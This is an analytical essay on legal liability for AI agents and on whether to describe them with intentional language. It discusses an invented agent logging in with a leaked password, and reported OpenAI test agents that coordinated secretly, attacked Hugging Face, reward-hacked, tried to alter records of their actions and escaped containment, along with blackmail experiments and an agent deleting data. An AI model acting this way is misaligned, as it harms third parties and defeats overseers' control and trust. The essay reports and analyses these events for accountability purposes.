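In an invented example, a furniture shop buys an AI agent to track wholesale prices. One wholesaler's price list is behind a login page. The agent finds a password that one of the wholesaler's employees posted online by mistake, logs in, and copies the price list along with 4,000 customer records. The wholesaler spends $100,000 investigating the break-in and warning its customers.

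Under the hacking statute, the prosecutor needs a person who intended the access. The shop's owner wanted prices but knew nothing about the password, and the developer knew even less. The agent may have had intent in a thin sense, but the prosecutor can't charge it, so nobody has committed this crime. If the owner reads the agent's log the next morning and sends the agent back for newer prices, the prosecutor has a much stronger case, because the owner now knows about the password. This is true even if the two logins look identical in the wholesaler's server records.

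In a negligence case, the wholesaler would argue that the shop should have taken precautions. Judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, described reasonable care with a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter that stops the agent from using passwords nobody gave it costs $2,000 a year, and the chance of such a break-in without the filter is 5% a year. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000, or $5,000, so the shop should have bought the filter.

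Hand's formula does not include the agent's intent, but the agent's goal-directedness affects the result. The formula assumes that the precaution works. If an agent blocked by the filter finds another route three times out of four, the filter prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, or $1,250, and is not worth its price. The shop could then defend not buying the filter, but it would have more trouble defending its decision to give such an agent internet access at all.

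The wholesaler could bring a product liability claim against the developer, arguing that the agent was defective because the developer could cheaply have sold it with the filter built in. The wholesaler would not have to prove that the agent had any intent, but it would have to persuade the court that software counts as a product. American courts have long been reluctant to accept this, though they have recently become more willing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in a case over a teenager's suicide.

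The wholesaler could still lose both civil cases, because under either rule American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. It would face the same obstacle if an ordinary but badly written program had copied the records.

### Risky agents without intentions

The best-known proposal for filling such gaps comes from Ayres and Balkin (2024). In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they accept that current AI programs "do not have intentions in the way that humans do", and warn that if liability depends on intent, people could avoid it by using a program.

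Ayres and Balkin point out that courts already have two ways of dealing with minds they cannot examine. A court can ascribe an intention, as when it treats someone who was certain to cause an injury as having wanted to cause it. Or it can ignore intention and compare the conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would use both, so that nobody gets a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program would have to meet a standard of reasonableness. Where a human would face a higher standard, such as a financial adviser's duty to a client, the same standard would apply when a company uses a program for the job.

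Defamation shows how this would work. In American law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If someone asks a chatbot to list another person's crimes and it invents some, Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in the chatbot. They want courts to compare it to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material with reasonable care, test the model, filter its output and warn users. A warning alone would not excuse a bad design. A user who sets out to obtain damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, and publishes it would count as acting with actual malice, because the user does have intentions.

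They treat copyright similarly. Damages can reach $150,000 per work when someone infringes willfully, and in their view a model cannot act willfully. They would let an AI company claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filters that block long passages from the training data.

The proposal would still work if its premise were false. A court could judge OpenAI by what it should have done to contain its agents, even if they did act for reasons that they represented. This is a strength, because a judge would not have to settle the questions about role-play and goals that have divided researchers.

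The proposal is weakest in criminal law. Ayres and Balkin defend objective standards by arguing that intent requirements protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect. For example, the Supreme Court requires prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker understood the effect of the words, partly so that people are not afraid to speak. A program has no such fear, but the furniture shop's owner can, and the owner would pay the fine or go to prison. If carelessness were enough to convict the owner when an agent breaks into a computer system, the owner would be worse off than someone who carelessly entered the same system by hand.

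Ayres and Balkin could reply that their main aim is to make companies bear the costs of the risks they create, which civil damages and regulation can do without convicting anyone. Criminal law would still have a gap in cases like the first login, but that may matter little if nobody in such a case deserves punishment. For companies that knowingly run dangerous agents, a legislature could make running them recklessly a crime. Prosecutors would then have to prove that a person or company was reckless.

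*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates an entity's legal status from how courts attribute intent and responsibility, so a court could treat a system as acting intentionally without making it a legal person. Humans or companies would still bear the responsibility. Under this approach, evidence about a system's goals would matter in court, and so would the difficulty of interpreting it.

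Both proposals work only if someone can be held responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan writes, in a paper abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that the law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each has acted through human officeholders whom courts can find, question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, came forward only anonymously. The operator's neglect of the agent might well have breached a standard of reasonable care, but Shambaugh would have needed to learn the operator's name before suing.

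### An airline disowns its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal has dealt with a company that tried to deny responsibility for its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused his claim.

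In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

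The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot intended to mislead Moffatt, or had any intentions at all. The airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because employers are responsible for what their staff tell customers. Air Canada said it would comply with the decision. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind courts in Canada or elsewhere.

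### New rules in California and Europe

California has since barred defendants from making a similar argument. The governor signed AB 316, written by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

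The effect of AB 316 depends on other rules, because it removes a defense but creates no new liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside the state's older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A victim still has to prove a claim of that kind, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. In the break-in example, the furniture shop could not defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a price-tracking program to look for passwords.

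The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Under the directive, the maker is liable if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect, regardless of the system's or the maker's intent. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely. Makers can generally escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

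The directive is in force, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so courts have not yet applied it to any cases about AI. A second proposed directive would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing it.

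The new rules would do little for a victim like Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it covers only death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It also applies only to products a company has supplied to others, and OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack. So the directive leaves a gap for dangerous systems still in testing, whether or not the agents had intent.

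### California's suit against OpenAI

The first state lawsuit over the attack relies on laws under which the agents' intent does not matter. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly developed advanced models without adequate ones.

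Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could find new security flaws and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. He says the company still tested them in a flawed environment, without the safeguards it uses in public products, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out.

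On the same page, Bonta writes that the models "do not behave predictably", which seems to conflict with the claim that the attack was foreseeable. The two are compatible if only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not how it happens. The owner of a dog that has bitten several people can foresee another bite without knowing whom the dog will bite. Many legal systems hold such an owner liable because he knew the dog tended to bite, regardless of what the dog intended.

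OpenAI could answer that nobody knew about some of the flaws the agents used, so nobody could have foreseen this particular attack. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer who uses this kind of defense, pointing to a new or obscure chain of causes, puts responsibility in the wrong place. If courts agree, evidence that a company's agents regularly look for ways around obstacles will weaken the company's defense, even though each workaround is a surprise. Courts could then count evidence of goal-directedness against the developer without having to call it intent.

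According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, but the orders may well matter more to the company than the penalties.

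California's case against OpenAI has barely begun, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), from November 23, reports Bonta's public defense of the suit and no ruling. Other claims against AI companies are also pending. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among its grounds. In November, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". It attributes knowledge to the companies, alleging they know they have no reliable way to control the systems.

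OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a case about reasonable care, that reply could both help and hurt the company. A defendant can cite industry practice as evidence that it behaved reasonably, but a danger that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. Following industry practice also doesn't always protect a company. In 1932, Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for failing to equip them with working radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugboat owners did so at the time. Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution.

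## Is it worse to read too much purpose into these systems or too little?

A court can often decide a case without asking what an AI system wanted, but anyone describing an incident has to choose verbs for what the system did. On August 29, 2026, three days after METR and OpenAI published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described it in language that people were still arguing about two months later.

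In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) described three "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. The first passed messages through the company's shared software service until early July, the second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's own systems. Patel compared one coordinating agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He wrote that agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found the message board, and that working on an impossible task had probably felt to them like a week of banging their heads against a wall.

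### The argument over "civilizations"

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called Dwarkesh Patel's account "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of Seth's post. Seth wrote that agents do not feel, assume, want or figure out anything, and cannot sacrifice themselves because they were never alive. He wrote that they only follow their code, like water running downhill. He thought Patel's language would distract people from OpenAI's lax containment, lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

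The comparison with water is only partly apt. Water blocked by a dam runs out wherever it can without having any purpose, but it never climbs a hill to reach a lower valley on the other side. The agents did something like climbing that hill when they held back an answer that would have passed and spent days trying to make it look legitimate. Their tendencies came from training. The code only runs the network, and no one wrote instructions in it to attack Hugging Face.

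Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had made a narrower objection the day before Patel's essay appeared. She was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had described agents as "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm. Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, a Nosian Magazine article, that Kasirzadeh asked AI safety researchers to stay rigorous and drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". One can agree with her and still think the agents had goals. It is accurate to say that an agent accepted a test that might end its run, and this description leaves open why it accepted.

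Patel defended himself in an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He wrote that he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, and that he didn't "see the value in refusing to use the language of intention" for behavior that people need such concepts to understand. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with the essay's research, told Axios in *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* that it was extremely hard to discuss the incident in other terms. He said earlier models had cheated like a student looking at an answer sheet, but this was more like a whole class trying to break into the teacher's office to rewrite its answers.

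Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He thinks people who see these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. Hurley uses Shevlin's disagreement with Kasirzadeh to reject a theory that the dispute divides Google from Anthropic. OpenAI was divided too. Sam Altman insisted the technology was a tool, while a researcher there who posts as "roon" thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future.

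On September 23, the Associated Press Stylebook, a guide for journalists, posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives them human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident metaphysical claims. Shevlin pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people often use mental language without meaning it literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI answered that AIs clearly think and understand, since they can solve famous mathematical problems on their own. His reply addresses thinking and understanding, but solving a problem does not show that a system feels anything, and it is little evidence of what the system wants.

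The AP Stylebook's first guidance on AI, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, already warned against attributing human characteristics to these systems. But Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the May 2026 edition has an entry describing AI agents as designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. It is hard to explain what acting on someone's behalf means without mentioning a result the agent is trying to bring about.

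The AP wants journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli defends this advice with a story about a young relative who had learned on an earlier vacation that the hotel Wi-Fi password was a surname and room number, and used this to get online and play a game. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. This was "just a child with good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation", she writes. The story is a good argument against calling agents wild or superintelligent, but it explains the child's behavior partly by motivation. A parent who knew about that motivation would expect the child to try something else when the hotel changed the password, and the AP's list doesn't include anything comparable about AI systems.

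The dispute becomes easier to settle if one takes Patel's words separately.

| Patel's wording | What he attributes to the agents | What researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| They "became giddy with excitement" | A feeling | Only that they wrote excited messages |
| They "naturally assumed" that someone would check for cheating | An expectation | Whether they act differently after reading that nobody checks |
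| Many "died trying" | A death | Whether an agent gives up other things to keep running, but not whether it loses anything when it stops |
| They formed a "civilization" | A society with a history | Whether later agents use what earlier ones left behind |

Seth rejects all four descriptions together, but the evidence for the second is much stronger than for the first, because the agents did behave as if a scorer would check how they got their answers. The evidence also supports a small part of the fourth, since later agents used material that earlier ones had left. But a shared folder of instructions would be enough for that, and most people mean much more by a civilization.

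### Who would have predicted it?

Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that thinking of AI systems as human-like predicts their behavior much better than thinking of them as stochastic parrots. He writes that at OpenAI, some agents let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves, some helped the group with no immediate benefit, planners directed other agents, and a few argued or refused. In his view, picturing the agents as something like people explains all of these behaviors at once, while picturing only a computer program requires a new theory for each.

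He is explaining events after they happened, which is much easier than forecasting them. He says that his side arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, and that the other side was still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025, but he quotes no forecast. In a footnote he concedes that the comparison is partly unfair, because someone can underestimate what AI systems will be able to do and still be right about how human-like they are. Salvaggio was also writing after the event when he said that anyone who optimizes a model to find exploits should expect it to find them. Neither cites a forecast from before July about how agents would behave in a test like this.

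We can reconstruct what each approach might have forecast, but hindsight makes such reconstructions unreliable. The explanation "it predicts text" would not have led to any particular forecast. A forecast based on how OpenAI had trained the research model is a better rival to the human picture.

| What happened | Forecast from picturing 1,200 people | Forecast from the model's training |
|---|---|---|
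| Agents built a message board | Likely | Likely, because training had sometimes rewarded such channels |
| Some risked their own tasks for the group | Possible | Possible, because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate |
| Over 90% of the agents who had been on the board for four hours joined the attack | Unlikely | More likely, because most were copies of one model |
| No agent reported the attack to a human | Very unlikely | Hard to say |

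The last row fits the human picture least well. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that nobody reported it would be 0.99^1,200, or about six in a million. The real chance would be higher because people follow a crowd, but silence from that many people would still be surprising.

Recorded forecasts would allow a fairer comparison, and they can be scored with the same penalty that developers use to train language models. In an invented example, a forecaster who pictures the agents as people gives an 80% chance that they will cooperate and a 90% chance that at least one will report an attack. A forecaster who studies the agents' training gives 60% and 30%. The agents then cooperate and nobody reports anything. The first forecaster's penalty is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.5, and the second's is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7, or about 0.9. The first forecaster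 did worse overall despite being more confident about the cooperation, which was the striking event. A list like Goedecke's would not show this, because it includes only the behaviors that fit.

Goedecke also treats describing a system by its goals as the same thing as describing it as a person. He is right that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than a remark about multiplying numbers. But Stockfish is not at all like a person. The example supports describing a system by its goals and information, which is Dennett's intentional stance, and gives no reason to expect loyalty or a conscience. In another footnote, he tells readers who think a parrot trained on human text would naturally act like a human that they already agree with him. By that standard, most people who say that a model is playing a role also agree with him, and would make the same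 forecasts.

Experiments have contradicted forecasts that assumed too little purpose and forecasts that assumed too much. Researchers who had expected Claude to write word by word were surprised to find that it chose a rhyme in advance. Sutradhar and Roger's instruction about serving clients did not raise the rate of blackmail, though it should have if the model had been working out how to reach its goal. Words such as "expects" and "is trying to" are useful when they lead to a test like this, but "giddy" does not help predict what a model will do.

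### Does the wording move the blame?

Economist Christian Catalini told people to stop anthropomorphizing because it "points attention at the wrong problem and the wrong solution". He argued that the labs are in a race and that security slows them down. Olson similarly complains in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that words such as "conspiring" and "rogue" make it easy to forget that OpenAI had seen warning signs and failed to act on them.

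Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the same concern to laws and government contracts. The phrase "AI makes a decision" in a rule blurs the difference between software producing an output and people deciding to use it. Brookings wants statutes to keep "decide" for people and institutions and to use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software. An agency would name the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of saying that AI verifies identity. This is good drafting advice, whatever one thinks of AI minds, because a regulator would know whom to call. But Brookings does not measure how much changing the wording shifts blame.

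Several experiments have tried to measure this. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) began with a portrait that Christie's promoted as the creation of an algorithm and sold for $432,500. The money went to the art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to the 19-year-old programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused. In their second study, the researchers described an AI system to some participants as a tool used by an artist, and to others as an artist itself. Those told it was an artist gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the human artist, as critics of such language would expect, but they also gave more to the technologist who had built the learning algorithm. The pattern held whether the picture won praise or broke copyright law.

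So wording of this kind may shift blame from the person who uses a system to the person who made it. In the case of MJ Rathbun, it would favor the anonymous operator over the companies whose models the operator used. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the experiment doesn't clearly predict what would happen in that case.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a scenario closer to a news story. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. One version made the chatbot the agent, saying it "made an error" while trying to help. The other made it the instrument, saying that the company had designed it to give advice and that the bad recommendation "was generated by" it. Using a statistical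 model that accounted for the students' experience with AI, Petersen and Almor found that students assigned the company less responsibility when the chatbot was the agent, as critics of such language fear. The company's average responsibility ratings pointed the other way, at 72 out of 100 when the chatbot was the agent and 69 when it was the instrument, but Petersen and Almor consider these averages uninformative because many answers bunched at 50 and 100.

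That is weak evidence for their warning that such language stops people from holding companies accountable, because the result depends on the choice of model and the two versions also differed in how prominent the company was. The instrument version described Dr. A.I. as working from "the company's data", while the other referred to what the chatbot "knew".

Other research examines beliefs as well as wording. In the first study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people divided responsibility for an AI's wrongdoing among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. The AI's average share was about 8%. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much mind people saw in the AI was associated with about four percentage points more blame for it and three fewer for the company. But the shares had to total 100%, so more blame for the AI meant less for others, and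 a correlation does not show which belief came first. After further experiments that gave an AI a name, an age, a dog and a favorite film, Joo concludes that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it, but is more tentative about whether the company benefits.

People may still blame something they call a tool. In the first study of *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants gave an AI assistant a share of the responsibility, even though most described it as a tool when asked afterward.

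Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that human-like descriptions of an AI system increase the blame people place on it, but they do not establish that people then blame its makers less. Goedecke points out that people can blame a system more without excusing the company behind it. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, holding the company responsible would not require proof that the interns were mindless.

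### The opposite excuse

A company can also escape scrutiny by saying too little about what its system was doing. When Gemini told the student in Michigan to die, Google called the reply "non-sensical" and the incident isolated. Both descriptions suggest there was nothing to explain, and draw attention away from how often such replies occur and what in the training or the conversation made a hostile reply probable.

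Joo opens with a similar case. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left almost all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of the first round of Covid vaccinations, while including some administrators and remote workers. Its leaders apologized and blamed "very complex algorithms". This made people's choice about priorities look like a technical accident, even though the leaders did not credit the algorithm with any thoughts.

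Technical language can also support an accusation. Jared Kubin, an investor whom Marcus quotes, mocked the word "civilizations" because the agents had merely written text files and directory names to a shared drive. He used this description to attack OpenAI's security, asking how its technical staff could have allowed it. Blame depends on whether a description connects the behavior to someone's decision, and both "the agents conspired" and "the output was nonsense" can omit that connection.

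Efforts to name the responsible people can attribute too much purpose to them. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends wording that assigns agency to the people who use a system. Navaroli's column does this in the phrase "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face". But there is no evidence that anybody at OpenAI wanted the hack, and a reader could take the phrase to mean that the company had attacked a rival. In the exchange with Shevlin, the researcher Matthew Kenney said that "OpenAI built a system that hacked" Hugging Face, which is more accurate and just as critical of OpenAI.

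### Using both stances

Salvaggio wants people to combine two of Dennett's ways of predicting a system. People taking the intentional stance ask what the model is trying to do. In the design stance, as Salvaggio uses it, they ask where the "trying" came from and what the designers were trying to get the model to do. Salvaggio's design stance is somewhat broader than Dennett's because it includes the training, the missing safeguards and the commercial pressure that led to both.

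The agents' attempts to alter the record of their actions show why it helps to have both kinds of explanation. The agents expected a scorer to read the record, which explains why they wanted to change it and suggests that they would lose interest if they learned that nobody was checking. To decide what to change in the next model, OpenAI also needs to know that its training had rewarded improvised message channels and successful cheating. But someone who knew only about the training would have had trouble guessing that agents with the right answer would decline to submit it.

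Salvaggio also criticizes people who use only the design stance. He writes that they treat the model as completely predictable, or assume that anyone who asks what it was trying to do has been fooled into believing it has a mind. Seth's remark about code comes close to this view.

But Salvaggio mainly criticizes the industry, which he accuses of a "radical intentionalist stance" that rejects explanations from design outright. He thinks this helps companies by moving accountability from the design to the machine and by steering regulation toward products and away from the firms that make them. His example is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who left over fears of an AI catastrophe. Coxon said the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. He also blamed competition for the neglect of safety, but Salvaggio objects that Coxon did not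 ask how that pressure had shaped the model.

Coxon's description of the agents agrees with what METR found, so its fault is in what it leaves out. Salvaggio's claim goes too far as a charge against the whole industry. OpenAI traced the attack to persistence and reward hacking that training had encouraged, and Anthropic's researchers attributed Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training. Both companies therefore published explanations based on design. The charge is more plausible when applied to what people in the industry say in interviews and on social media, which reaches far more people than a technical report.

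### What each mistake costs

People responding to an incident usually cannot wait for philosophers to agree on whether the system had a purpose, and some repairs are necessary either way. OpenAI needed better containment and monitoring whether the agents were pursuing a goal or had gotten through a security gap by accident. Which interpretation is right affects the response only after that gap is closed.

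In an invented example, a company's agents have got out of a test, and it has closed the route they used. It thinks there is a probability q that they will find another way out, which would cost $1 million. For $50,000, it can study what the agents were after and search for other routes, which would prevent half of such repeats. The search is worth its price if

q × 0.5 × $1,000,000 > $50,000

or if q is above 10%. So an engineer who is 85% sure that the escape was a fluke should still order the search. Suppose the company could instead stop all its agents until it has rebuilt the test environment, at a cost of $400,000, and prevent every repeat. This costs $350,000 more than the search and prevents the other half of the repeats, so it is the better choice only if q is above 70%. Reading too little purpose into the agents is expensive here because the search is cheap. Reading in too much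 becomes expensive when it leads to drastic measures on weak evidence.

OpenAI made something like the first mistake. According to Patel, when the agents' messages crashed the shared service in early July, the company repaired the flaw the agents had exploited and wiped their message board without realizing that they had been communicating. Axios reported warning signs from late June, which suggest instead that some people at OpenAI knew about the messages but did not treat them as a sign of what the agents would do next. In either case, agents had found a new way to leave notes within days of the repair.

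Reading too much purpose into a system can also do practical damage. If Jason Lemkin had trusted Replit's agent like a remorseful colleague, he might have given up on deleted data that he was able to restore. A team that thinks of stopping an agent as killing it may hesitate when it needs to act quickly. A team absorbed in the story of Philip and Alexander could spend its first hours reading their messages instead of canceling the passwords they stole.

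For people who repair systems, underestimating goals is usually the worse mistake, because it makes them trust a repair that the agents can get around. It is safer to assume that an agent may look for another route, and test whether it does, than to assume it won't. This is no reason to assume that the agent feels anything or to believe its account of itself. For journalists and lawmakers, who influence whom the public holds responsible, the larger risk is leaving people out of the description. A journalist could write that the agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test, that they expected a check which did not exist, and that OpenAI had trained most of them to persist and then left them unmonitored. This would break the spirit of the AP's rule against "want", but readers would learn what the agents might do next and who could have stopped them.
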